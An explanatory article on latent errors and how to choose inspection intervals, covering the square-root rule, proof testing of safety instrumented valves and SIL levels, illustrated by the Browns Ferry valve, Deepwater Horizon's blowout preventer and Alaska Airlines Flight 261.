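# Latent Errors, Scrubbing and Optimal Inspection Intervals

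## What a latent error is and why the interval between checks matters

A latent error is an incorrect state that nobody has noticed, usually because nothing has yet depended on the affected part of the system. A safety valve can jam while it stands idle, a stored bit can flip in a file that nobody opens, and the notes of an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools) can contain a false statement for weeks. Normal operation does not reveal such errors, so operators look for them with periodic checks such as inspection, proof testing or, for computer memory and disks, scrubbing. Each check takes time, costs money or causes wear, but a longer interval between checks gives an error more time to do harm. Since the 1950s, reliability theorists have studied how to choose this interval.

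### A valve at Browns Ferry

On 23 October 2010, operators at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, tried to start one of the Unit 1 reactor's two cooling loops after shutting the reactor down for refuelling. The control-room lights indicated that the loop's 24-inch injection valve was open, but no water flowed. After 110 seconds the operators stopped the pump and switched to the other loop, which worked. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, reported in *Licensee Event Report 259/2010-003-02* (2012) that the valve's disc, the part that blocks or frees the flow, had come off its stem and wedged in the seat. It stayed there when the drive moved the stem to the open position.

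The valve failed because the threads that held its disc assembly together had been too small since it was installed in 1968 or 1969. The Authority concluded from data on the valve's motor that the disc separated some time before November 2008. Water still passed through the loop in March 2009, the last time anyone confirmed that the valve worked, so the loose disc must have blocked the flow some time after that. The plant's operating rules allow one loop to be out of action for seven days, but this one may have been out for as long as 19 months.

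No accident required the loop in that time, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2011) still rated the finding "red", the highest of its four levels, because the defect could have led to core damage in certain accidents. The NRC disagreed with the Authority's argument that the valve would still have opened and supplied the necessary water.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A **fault** is the cause, here the undersized threads. An **error** is the wrong state that the fault produces, here the loose disc. A **failure** is wrong service that somebody experiences, here the pump running without delivering water. An error is **latent** while it is present but undetected. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the system either never uses the part that is wrong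 or overwrites it before using it.

The terms depend on which level of the system is being described, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A jammed valve has failed, but for the reactor it is a fault that may never matter. This is why writers on maintenance say "undetected failure" where a computer scientist would say "latent fault" or "latent error". All three terms mean that something is wrong and nobody knows it yet.

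Two measures describe how well checks deal with latent errors. **Detection latency** is the time between when an error arises and when somebody finds it. For the loose disc, this was almost two years or longer. **Detection coverage** is the share of the errors present that a check finds.

At Browns Ferry, coverage was the weaker of the two. Technicians had tested the valve on 31 October 2008 and recorded the motor's current. The NRC pointed out in its letter to the Authority, *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), that the test results already contained evidence of a detached disc. The test procedure had no pass criteria, and nobody concluded that the disc had detached. Repeating the test every month with the same procedure would probably have changed little.

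### How much of the time a fault is present

Leave coverage aside for the moment and suppose that a check finds everything. Faults arrive at a constant rate λ, the expected number of new faults per hour. Every T hours somebody checks the system and repairs whatever is wrong. A fault is about equally likely to arrive at any moment between two checks, so on average it arrives halfway and then waits T/2 hours. With λ new faults an hour, each lasting T/2 hours, the system contains a fault for about

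λT/2

of the time.

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, use probability to reach the same result for industrial safety devices. The chance that a device has developed a fault by time t after its last check is 1 − e^(−λt). While λt is small (they suggest below 0.1), this is very nearly λt, which rises linearly from zero just after one check to λT just before the next, and so averages λT/2. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). At λT = 0.1, the device is faulty 4.8% of the time by the exact formula and 5% by the approximation, which is therefore slightly cautious.

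### The square-root rule

Now put a price on both sides. Let each check cost c, and let each hour in the faulty state cost h. Checks then cost c/T an hour and faults cost hλT/2 an hour, and the total is

C(T) = c/T + hλT/2.

Frequent checks make the first term large, and rare checks the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + hλ/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/(hλ)).

At this interval the two terms are equal, and the cost is at its minimum of √(2chλ) an hour. Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than its inputs, so equipment that breaks down four times as often needs checks only twice as often.

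If a check costs 500, a faulty state costs 20 an hour, and faults occur once per 10,000 hours on average, the optimal interval is T* = √(1,000/0.002), or about 707 hours, roughly one check a month. The total cost is about 1.41 an hour, half for checks and half for faults. A fault stays hidden for 354 hours on average, and the system is in a faulty state about 3.5% of the time.

The table shows what happens at other intervals, with figures rounded.

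| Interval (hours) | Time with a fault | Checks, per hour | Faults, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | 0.9% | 2.83 | 0.18 | 3.01 |
| 354 | 1.8% | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.77 |
| 707 | 3.5% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1,414 | 7.1% | 0.35 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 2,828 | 14.1% | 0.18 | 2.83 | 3.01 |

(The last row stretches the approximation; the exact share there is 12.9%.)

An interval twice or half the best one raises the cost by only 25%, and one that is 50% too long raises it by about 8%. An interval k times the best one multiplies the cost by (k + 1/k)/2, whatever the values of c, h and λ. Because the cost is so flat near its minimum, errors in estimating these inputs raise it relatively little. For example, underestimating the fault rate by a factor of four doubles the chosen interval, which raises the cost by 25%.

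The flatness applies only to cost. Doubling the interval also doubles the time the system spends in a faulty state, which for some equipment matters more. Nakagawa's textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* (2005) treats the two aims as separate problems for a standby generator. One is to find the interval with the lowest expected cost, and the other is to find the longest interval that keeps the chance of a dead generator in a power cut below a chosen limit. In the example above, a limit of 1% would require a check every 200 hours, which costs 2.70 an hour, nearly double the minimum, with c and h unchanged.

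### Where the mathematics comes from

Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, traces the problem to a 1956 model by Savage for standby equipment such as fire-fighting apparatus. In 1960 Barlow and Hunter set up the version that became standard, with a fixed cost per check and a penalty for each hour between the breakdown and its discovery. For a constant fault rate they showed that the best interval solves

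e^(λT) − λT − 1 = λc/h,

and that the square-root rule is its approximation when faults are rare. The numbers above give 699 hours by this equation. Barlow and Hunter minimised the cost per fault, however. Minimising the exact cost per hour instead, with repairs free, gives 724 hours. Given how flat the optimum is, the differences from 707 do not matter. *Inspection Policies* also points out that the rule has the same form as the classical formula for how long a business should wait between orders of stock, with the cost of an order in place of c, the cost of holding stock in place of h and the rate of demand in place of λ.

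A constant fault rate does not describe parts that wear, because they become more likely to fail as they age. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan proved that a cheapest inspection schedule exists for any continuous distribution of the time to failure with a finite mean, and they showed how to compute it for a broad class of parts that age.

Write t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on for the times of the checks, F(t) for the probability that the part has broken down by time t, and f(t) for the corresponding density. Then the best schedule satisfies

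t₍ₖ₊₁₎ − tₖ = [F(tₖ) − F(t₍ₖ₋₁₎)] / f(tₖ) − c/h.

The equation comes from moving one check slightly later and seeing what changes. A breakdown that has already happened since the previous check goes undetected for longer, which costs money. But a breakdown during the added time is found at this check instead of the next one, which saves a whole interval of waiting and one further check. At the best schedule, these two effects cancel.

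Once the first check time, t₁, is fixed, the equation gives all the others, so the analyst only has to find t₁. The initial guess is the time at which the expected loss before the first check equals the cost of one check. The analyst then computes the later times from it. The first check was too late if the intervals begin to grow, and too early if one of them turns negative. In either case, the analyst corrects t₁ and computes the later times again.

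For ageing parts of this class, the intervals between checks shrink. *Inspection Policies* gives an example in which the breakdown rate rises in proportion to age, the mean life is about 443 hours (taking the hour as the unit) and a check costs as much as 10 hours of undetected breakdown. The first check comes after 206 hours, the next three follow at intervals of 102, 85 and 75 hours, and by the fourteenth check the interval is 47 hours. The square-root rule would give a fixed interval of 94 hours, which is far too short for a new part and too long for an old one.

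Munford found the exact calculation slow and expensive on the computers of 1976, and checking at fixed intervals was far easier in practice. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) offers a simpler method when checks are frequent, which approximates them as a continuous stream whose density changes with the part's age. This gives the square-root rule again, with the breakdown rate at the part's current age in place of the constant λ.

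### What the rule takes for granted

The simple formula rests on several assumptions, and Browns Ferry broke more than one of them.

Assuming a constant failure rate is more reasonable for complex equipment than for a single part. Munford cites a 1960 result by Drenick for systems with many independent components, where any component's failure stops the system and repair makes that component new again. After such a system has run for a long time, the times between breakdowns come close to the constant-rate pattern.

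Calculations that assume faults are independent can overstate protection. Browns Ferry had six valves of the same type, and the Authority thought all of them might have the undersized threads. The other five were intact. If they had been defective too, the second cooling loop would have offered much less protection than such a calculation suggests.

*Checks are perfect.* Suppose instead that each check finds a given fault with probability p, independently of earlier checks. The average latency then rises from T/2 to T(1/p − 1/2), so with p = 0.5 it triples, and the best interval in the example drops from 707 to about 408 hours. Shortening the interval helps only against random misses. It does not help if the test cannot detect a certain kind of fault, as the position lights could not show a loose disc. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) gives exact schedules for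 tests that can miss faults and that take time to carry out, both of which the basic model leaves out.

Checks can damage the equipment they test. At Browns Ferry, surveillance tests trapped water pressure between two valves, and according to the Authority, the force of opening against that pressure pulled the weak threads apart. If each check has a probability q of breaking the equipment, and the next check finds the damage, the equipment is out of action for roughly a fraction q of the time from this cause alone. Changing the interval does not remove this loss.

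*The costs are known.* The price of a check is usually easy to find, but h is often a guess. For standby equipment, Munford derives h from the frequency and cost of emergencies. If emergencies arrive at random, once every A hours on average, and meeting one without working equipment costs K, then h is about K/A, as long as checks come much more often than emergencies. The 20 an hour in the example could come from a loss of 2 million and one emergency every 100,000 hours. Either figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Keller also gives a schedule that limits the worst case when even the breakdown rate is unknown.

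### How harm grows between checks

The basic model applies the same penalty to every hour in the faulty state, but the harm this penalty represents can build up in different ways.

A latent error can lead to harm in several ways. The failed part may be needed. A broken standby generator, the standard example from Nakagawa (1980) to Ito and Nakagawa (2023), does no harm until the mains supply stops. A second fault may also join the first, as when two bits flip in one memory word and the code can't correct them, though it could have corrected either alone. A defect may also grow. *Optimal Test Interval for a Monotone Safety System* (Aven, 2009) allows for a delay between a component's first defect and its breakdown, during which an inspection can still prevent the breakdown. Finally, the error may spoil work already done. On Munford's production line, the owner has to scrap or rework everything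 made since the last good check, so each fault wastes a full interval of output instead of half of one, and the best interval in the example falls from 707 to 500 hours.

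## Proof-testing an emergency shutdown valve

An emergency shutdown valve stays open in a pipeline for years and closes only if something goes wrong, such as the gas pressure rising too high. It is the final element of a **safety instrumented system**. Sensors such as pressure transmitters measure the state of the process, and a logic solver (usually a small dedicated computer) compares their readings with a limit and triggers the valve to close if a reading crosses it. Such a system generally has to act less than once a year, according to *Optimization of maintenances following proof tests for the final element* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

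Electronic parts can test themselves continuously, but diagnostics can measure almost nothing about a valve that only has to stand open. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a fault may therefore stay hidden until an emergency or a test in which the valve closes completely. A valve can be faulty simply because it closes too slowly. One in Zhang and colleagues' paper should close in 12 seconds, give or take 3. If corrosion or a weakened spring slows it to 18 seconds, it no longer protects the plant.

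Closing the valve and timing it would reveal both kinds of fault. But a full closure often stops production, and shutting down and restarting a plant has its own risks, so operators want to know how rarely they can run this test.

### What the standards require

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern this decision. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants. Neither prescribes a fixed test interval for valves. The plant's owner sets a target for the safety function and must show that the equipment meets it at the chosen interval.

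The usual target is the **average probability of failure on demand** (PFDavg), which is the chance that the safety function does not work if an emergency arises at a random moment. It equals the share of time the equipment is faulty, so for a single valve with perfect tests it is λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous faults that the system's own diagnostics cannot find. The standards sort PFDavg values into four **safety integrity levels** (SIL).

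| Level | PFDavg | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

PFDavg covers only random hardware faults, so it caps the level a safety function can claim but does not guarantee it. Safety also depends heavily on how people carry out the tests. Green and Bell want a written procedure that gives pass criteria and the expected response time, and a record of the equipment's condition as the crew found it and left it. The valve test at Browns Ferry lacked pass criteria.

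The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still in force in December 2026. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Among other changes, the new Part 1 has more detailed requirements for staff competence. IEC (2026) still sells IEC 61511 with the 2016 edition of Part 1 and its 2017 amendment.

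### One valve, tested once a year

Take a valve with λ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous hidden faults an hour, or about one in 71 years. (Green and Bell use this rate for a whole chain of single devices, and the arithmetic is the same.) With a perfect test every year, or 8,760 hours,

PFDavg = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0070,

which is inside the SIL 2 band. A test every two years doubles the figure to 0.014, and the valve drops to SIL 1. The longest interval that keeps it in SIL 2 is 12,500 hours, or about 17 months.

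Nobody can measure such a low rate on one valve. Green and Bell's example pools 750 devices working in the same conditions for ten years. Of these, 52 failed, 14 of them dangerously, and dividing 14 by 65.7 million operating hours gives a dangerous failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Chance alone makes a count of 14, and therefore PFDavg, uncertain by about a quarter. The yearly test in the example above leaves some room for this uncertainty, since λ could be 43% higher before the valve left the SIL 2 band.

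### Faults that the test cannot find

So far we have assumed a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen describe this as a test that takes place under the conditions of a real emergency, reveals every hidden fault and causes no new ones, followed by repair that leaves the equipment as good as new. Real tests fall short of this. Green and Bell mention crews that fail to test under normal process conditions, look for blockages in the thin pipes that lead to the pressure sensors, or check that the valve closes fully and tightly.

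Suppose the test can find only a share θ of the faults, and that the rest wait for a complete overhaul, which comes every T₀ hours. Each group of faults then has its own average waiting time:

PFDavg = θλT/2 + (1 − θ)λT₀/2.

With θ = 90%, a yearly test and an overhaul every ten years, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.0063 + 0.0070 = 0.0133, which is above the SIL 2 band. The 10% of faults that the test cannot find contribute more than the other 90%, because they go undetected for five years on average instead of six months. The probability also rises steadily between overhauls, from an average of 0.0070 in the first year to 0.0196 in the tenth.

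Testing more often has a limited effect, because even hourly tests would leave the 0.0070 that comes from the undetectable faults. The owner could get back below 0.01 by testing about every five and a half months, by overhauling the valve every five years while keeping the yearly test, or by using a better test that raises the coverage from 90% to just over 95%.

### Two valves and common causes

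Many plants put two valves in series, so that either can stop the flow. If their faults are independent and a crew tests both at the same time, then at time t after a test each valve is faulty with a probability of about λt, and both are faulty with a probability of (λt)². The average of this over the interval is (λT)²/3. For two valves like the one above it is 0.000065, which is in the SIL 4 band. (Squaring the average for one valve would give (λT)²/4, which is too low. The danger for both valves peaks at the same moment, just before the next test.)

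But two valves of the same make, in the same pipe, under the care of the same crew, can fail for the same reason. Corrosive gas may attack both, or a technician may fit the wrong part to both, and at Browns Ferry the owner feared that six valves shared one manufacturing defect. IEC 61508 allows for this with a factor β, the share of faults that strike both valves together. Such a fault disables the pair exactly as it would disable a single valve, so the pair has

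PFDavg ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

(The formula that Rausand and Lundteigen take from the standard also multiplies the first term by (1 − β)², which changes little.)

With β = 5%, the first term is still 0.000065, but the common-cause term is 0.00035, more than five times as large. The total of 0.00042 puts the pair in SIL 3 instead of SIL 4. The second valve makes the system about 17 times safer, compared with 107 times if all faults were independent. A third valve of the same kind would reduce the total only to 0.00035, because it would leave the common-cause term unchanged. The two terms are equal when β is 2λT/3, which is 0.9% here, so common causes dominate once more than about one fault in a hundred affects both valves.

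Imperfect tests also raise the probability of failure on demand for a pair of valves. With 90% test coverage and an overhaul every ten years, Rausand and Lundteigen's version of the formula gives 0.00088, just inside SIL 3.

Staggering the tests improves protection without adding any. The crew still tests each valve once a year, but six months apart, so the two are never both at the end of their interval. The independent term falls from (λT)²/3 to 5(λT)²/24, a reduction of 37.5%. The larger gain is in the common-cause term. The crew now tests one valve or the other within six months of a fault that affects both, and repairing that one valve is enough to restore the protection. The fault's average duration falls from T/2 to T/4, which halves the term. In the example, the total drops from 0.00042 to 0.00022. Separate dates also make it less likely that one technician will repeat the same mistake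 on both valves.

The gain from staggering depends on whether the test can detect the common fault and whether the crew can test one valve without shutting down the whole plant. If every test stops production, staggering doubles the number of stops.

### Moving the valve part of the way

A **partial-stroke test** checks whether the valve is stuck without requiring a shutdown. The valve moves perhaps 15 or 20% of the way towards closed and then returns, which usually does not disturb the flow. The test cannot show whether the valve would close completely or seal tightly, so the crew still has to close it fully from time to time.

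The formula for imperfect tests applies again, with the partial test in place of the yearly test and the full closure in place of the overhaul. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example of a partial test every 1,460 hours (two months) that finds 80% of the dangerous faults, and a full test every year. For the valve with λ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, this gives 0.0009 + 0.0014 = 0.0023, a third of the original 0.0070.

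An owner can use this gain to increase safety or to save money. The interval between full closures could grow from one year to about 4.3 years with PFDavg still at 0.0070. That is attractive where each closure loses a day's production, but it makes safety depend heavily on the partial test finding 80% of the faults. If the test finds only half of them, the same schedule gives a PFDavg of 0.016, which puts the valve in SIL 1 instead of the calculated SIL 2.

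Rausand and Lundteigen describe a method for estimating a coverage figure such as 80%. For each way the valve can fail, engineers estimate its share of all dangerous faults, partly from collections of field data such as the OREDA handbooks, and the chance that a partial stroke would detect it. A type of failure that accounts for 35% of faults, and that the test detects 95% of the time, adds about 33 percentage points to the coverage. The chance of detection depends both on whether a small movement can reveal the fault at all and on whether the reported result matches the real condition of the valve. The test equipment also affects it. The shares can come from data, but the chances of detection, which determine whether a 4.3-year interval is safe, are largely expert judgement.

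### Tests that do harm

Some tests damage the equipment, so testing more often may not lower PFDavg, although it always does in the simple formula. Zhang and colleagues mention that a complete closure can wear the valve's seat, the surface against which it seals. Srivastav, de Azevedo Vale and colleagues, in *Optimization of periodic inspection time of sis*, argue that current standards do not cover this situation well. The analysis in IEC 61508 assumes a constant fault rate, but the fault rate of a mechanical part may rise after every test. Srivastav and colleagues model the valve's condition as a series of stages and use simulation to find the test frequency with the lowest PFDavg.

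Technicians can also leave a fault behind after a test. Before testing a pressure transmitter, a technician closes a small valve to isolate it from the pipeline, and may forget to reopen that valve afterwards. To avoid shutting down the plant by accident, the technician may also switch on a bypass that stops the logic solver from acting, then forget to switch it off. Green and Bell's list for reviewing failed tests includes equipment that somebody had isolated from the process, disconnected or set up wrongly.

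Suppose each test leaves such a fault with probability q, and the fault lasts for a fixed time L before somebody notices it, perhaps on a monthly walk round the plant. With h as the cost of an hour in the faulty state, every test then carries an expected extra cost of qhL. This simply adds to the price c of the test, and the square-root rule becomes

T* = √(2(c + qhL)/(hλ)).

If a test costs 20,000, an hour in the faulty state costs 500 and λ is again 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, the best interval is 7,071 hours when tests never introduce faults. If one test in a hundred leaves a fault that lasts 720 hours, each test costs an extra 3,600 on average, and the best interval grows by 9% to 7,681 hours.

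The effect is larger for an owner who cares only about PFDavg, because then even tests that cost nothing have a best interval. The valve is faulty for a fraction qL/T + λT/2 of the time, which is lowest at T = √(2qL/λ). With the same numbers, the best interval is 3,000 hours and gives a PFDavg of 0.0048. Yearly testing gives 0.0078. Monthly testing gives 0.0104, which is worse than yearly testing and outside the SIL 2 band.

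If instead nobody notices the planted fault until the next test removes it, L equals T, and the extra cost per hour is qhT/T, or qh, at any interval, just as with checks that break the equipment. Planted faults therefore don't change the best interval, and the only way to reduce the loss from them is to make fewer mistakes or find them sooner, for example by having a second person check every bypass after the test. With q = 1%, planted faults alone disable the valve 1% of the time, so no test interval can bring it into SIL 2.

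### A published cost optimisation

Zhang and colleagues calculated the cheapest maintenance policy for a shutdown valve that wears out gradually. In their model, wear builds up at random and never reverses on its own, and an average valve would reach the point of failure after about 17 years. Operators test the valve once a year for 20 years. Each test costs 1 unit, and replacing a failed valve costs 10. Preventive maintenance, which removes some or all of the wear, costs between 1 and 8. Downtime costs 100,000.

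How much wear a crew should tolerate at a test before doing preventive maintenance depends on what the maintenance costs. If it costs 3, the cheapest policy is to do it once wear reaches 70% of the failure level. The best threshold rises to 75% at a cost of 5 and 80% at a cost of 8. For the first ten years, crews who wait until the valve fails pay about the same as those who do preventive maintenance. After that, the costs of waiting climb steeply, mainly because of downtime, and the valve is in SIL 1 most of the time. With maintenance at the 80% threshold, the valve never falls below SIL 2.

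In all three cases, the best maintenance removes all of the wear. This is partly because the model assumes that a complete restoration costs the same as a partial one, and the paper acknowledges that maintenance often becomes more expensive as a system ages.

The paper then replaces the yearly schedule with one in which the result of each test determines the date of the next, at most three years later. Under the most cautious assumption about future wear, the valve is tested after 3, 6, 9, 11.5, 14.5, 17 and 20 years, which makes 7 tests instead of 20. A slightly less cautious assumption adds an early test, because the predicted wear at year 6 is then too low to trigger maintenance and the next test has to follow only six months later.

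These savings come from a simulation with assumed wear rates. It also assumes that tests find every fault and cause no wear, which favours long intervals or simple schedules. The rule for setting the next test date is rather loose, because it lets an interval run until 5% of the simulated valves would have failed. By then the valve is well inside the SIL 1 range, although the paper's example requires SIL 3. Zhang and colleagues also outline a stricter method, in which the required SIL determines the interval.

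### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) records 11 deaths and 17 injuries. The well had a blowout preventer on the seabed, a 400-ton stack of valves and hydraulic rams built to close a well that is out of control. The last resort was its blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well.

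Two identical control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each activate this ram. If the rig lost contact with the preventer, an automatic "deadman" system, powered by batteries in the pods, was meant to activate it. Both pods contained hidden faults. According to the Board's announcement, *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed*, a wiring error led to a battery failure that disabled the blue pod. The yellow pod had a different wiring error, in a solenoid (an electrically operated valve) that controlled the shear ram, and a different battery failure. By luck, the yellow pod's two faults cancelled out, and it probably operated the ram that night. If the crew had found and repaired only one of those two faults, they could have disabled the pod that still worked.

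The crew could not monitor the charge of these batteries from the rig. No records show that anyone tested them in the factory acceptance test of June 2009, ten months before the accident. According to Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills*, an investigator for the Board said that the well's owner and the rig's operator had tested the preventer only as a whole, and that testing its individual safety systems would probably have revealed the bad wiring and the dead battery.

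Testing a redundant system only as a whole is a serious weakness, because the test succeeds as long as either half works. A fault in one half stays hidden until the other half also fails. If the crew tests the two shutdown valves above every year, but only as a pair, single faults accumulate. By the tenth year the term for independent faults has grown from 0.000065 to about 0.0018, or 28 times its original value. Testing the pair more often would help less than occasionally testing each valve.

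The hidden faults in the pods probably did not cause the blowout. The Board attributes the preventer's failure to a drill pipe that had buckled inside it during the emergency, a mechanism nobody had recognised before. Control Global lists the wiring and the battery among the contributing causes, but that is hard to reconcile with the Board's conclusion that the yellow pod probably worked. The faults do show how little margin was left, because one of the two redundant controls was dead and the other worked only by accident.

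### The American rules for blowout preventers

US regulators set fixed test intervals for blowout preventers instead of a target probability. The 14-day limit between pressure tests goes back to the Minerals Management Service's *Blowout Preventer (BOP) Testing Requirements for Drilling and Completion Operations* (1997), a proposal based on a study of how preventers had performed. The proposal became a final rule in 1998.

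The eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, a continuously updated online version of the regulation (the printed code is official), gives the rules as of 13 August 2026. Operators must pressure-test the preventer when they install it and then at least every 14 days, except for the blind shear rams, which may go 30 days. Each component must hold a low pressure and then a high one, in most cases for five minutes. Between pressure tests, crews must also operate the rams that close around the pipe every 7 days, and the shear rams every 14, to show that they move.

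An operator may ask for a 21-day schedule. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, will approve it if the operator has a suitable plan for monitoring the preventer's condition. The plan must include continuous surveillance of the control system's sensors, an analysis of how faults spread, a system for tracking failures, and quarterly reports. Approval also extends the interval for operating the shear rams to 21 days.

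By the λT/2 formula, extending the test interval from 14 to 21 days increases the average fraction of time in a faulty state by half. Monitoring can offset this increase. If it detects a share m of faults immediately and the rest wait for a test, the average falls to (1 − m)λT/2, and the 21-day schedule is as safe as the 14-day one when m is one third. The regulation requires monitoring tools and failure reports but sets no minimum for the share of faults they must detect.

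Several provisions address the kind of weakness that Macondo exposed. Crews must alternate between the control stations every week, on a schedule that exercises each pod. Before lowering a preventer to the seabed, they must test its emergency systems separately, following drawings of the actual circuits. On the seabed, they must test the deadman system again and confirm that the shear rams close and hold pressure.

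After that first seabed test, the section sets no regular interval for testing the deadman system again, though the regulator's district manager may require additional tests. Operators must also follow API Standard 53, the oil industry's own standard for this equipment, which NIST's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations Outer Continental Shelf Documents Incorporated* (2026) lists among the references that a rule of June 2026 updated. Under the federal text alone, a deadman battery that starts to drain the day after the seabed test could go without another deadman test for as long as the preventer stays on the well.

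## Inspecting a part that wears: Alaska Airlines Flight 261

A shutdown valve is usually either stuck or free, and a good test can detect a stuck valve at any time after it jams. A part that wears keeps working while the damage grows, so an inspector can prevent the failure only after the damage becomes measurable and before the part breaks.

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to the worn threads of a bronze nut.

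The nut was part of the jackscrew, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps the aircraft's nose at the right angle. A motor turns a long screw inside the nut to raise or lower the front of the stabiliser. On Flight 261 the threads of the nut had sheared off and the mechanism jammed. According to Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *From C-Check to Tragedy*, the jam came free when the pilots ran the motor again, and the screw slid through the nut until a stop at its lower end caught it. The aircraft dived. The pilots regained some control, but the stop could not carry the load of the tail and broke about nine minutes later.

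Mechanics monitor the threads with an **end-play check**. They pull on the stabiliser with a special tool and measure how far the screw moves within the nut. A new assembly has 0.003 to 0.010 inches of play, and anything above 0.040 inches requires a replacement, which costs $80,000 according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine. The designers expected the nut to lose 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours and to last 30,000 hours. The NTSB calculated that the threads start to give way after losing about 0.093 inches, which corresponds to an end play of roughly 0.10 inches.

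In September 1997, a mechanic measured exactly 0.040 on the accident aircraft, and an inspector wrote an instruction to replace the nut. Three days later, the lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the instruction, because 0.040 was within the limit, and ordered a new check. The new check gave 0.033 five times in a row, and the aircraft returned to service. It flew for nearly 9,000 more hours, and its next check was due in March 2000.

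If the first reading was right, the nut had lost about 0.033 inches in its first 17,700 hours. At that rate, the threads would have held for another 32,000 hours. Instead, they lost at least 0.060 inches in the next 9,000 hours, more than three times as fast. The NTSB found no effective grease on the threads and concluded that mechanics had skipped or improperly done at least the last greasing, and probably earlier ones.

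### How the intervals grew

Alaska Airlines had lengthened the intervals for both greasing and end-play checks several times. The table gives these intervals in flight hours, some of them converted from calendar months.

| From | Greasing | End-play check |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |
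| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

The NTSB could not establish what evidence, if any, the airline had presented for extending the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1996 the airline cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. That figure came from a review that had extended a whole package of tasks without analysing each one. The reviewers had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours or consulted the design engineers.

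The airline did the end-play check at every second "C check", a large periodic overhaul, so postponing C checks also made the end-play check less frequent. To justify the 1996 extension, the airline reviewed the maintenance records of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40, but it did not examine the end-play check separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, approved the change. The interval grew by 15% in calendar time, from 26 months to 30. But the aircraft were also flying more hours a month, so the interval in flight hours, which is what matters for wear, grew by about half.

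The NTSB named insufficient lubrication as the cause and listed both extensions, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* also blamed poor lubrication combined with the airline's long check interval. The NTSB also faulted the design, because nothing limited the consequences once the threads had failed. The nut had two sets of threads, but both carried the load on every flight and wore together, so they offered no more protection against wear than two valves with a common defect.

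### The delay-time model

In the λT/2 model, every hour with a latent fault is equally risky. But a worn nut is nearly harmless for thousands of hours and then fails, so the average time it spends worn is a poor measure of the danger, which depends on whether a check comes before the failure.

The **delay-time model** describes this case. A defect first becomes detectable, then causes a failure after a further delay x, which varies from one defect to the next with probability density f(x). Aven traces the model's basic form to a 1982 paper by Christer. *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant.

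Suppose that checks come every T hours and find every detectable defect, and that defects are equally likely to become detectable at any moment between two checks. A defect with a delay x longer than T always meets a check in time. One with a shorter delay causes a failure if it appears more than x hours before the next check, which happens with probability (T − x)/T. Averaging over all delays gives the share of defects that become failures:

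b(T) = ∫₀ᵀ ((T − x)/T) f(x) dx.

The answer depends heavily on how much the delays vary. If every defect takes exactly D hours to cause a failure, b(T) is zero up to T = D and 1 − D/T beyond it. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean D, b(T) = 1 − (D/T)(1 − e^(−T/D)), and some defects cause a failure before they are found, however short the inspection interval.

| Check interval | Failures, if every delay is D | Failures, if delays are exponential with mean D |
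|---|---|---|
| D/3 | 0% | 15% |
| D/2 | 0% | 21% |
| D | 0% | 37% |
| 2D | 50% | 57% |

The exponential case is equivalent to the λT/2 model. For short intervals, b(T) is about T/(2D), so failures occur at a rate of about λT/(2D). This is also the rate at which power cuts would occur while a generator was faulty, if they came at random, once every D hours on average.

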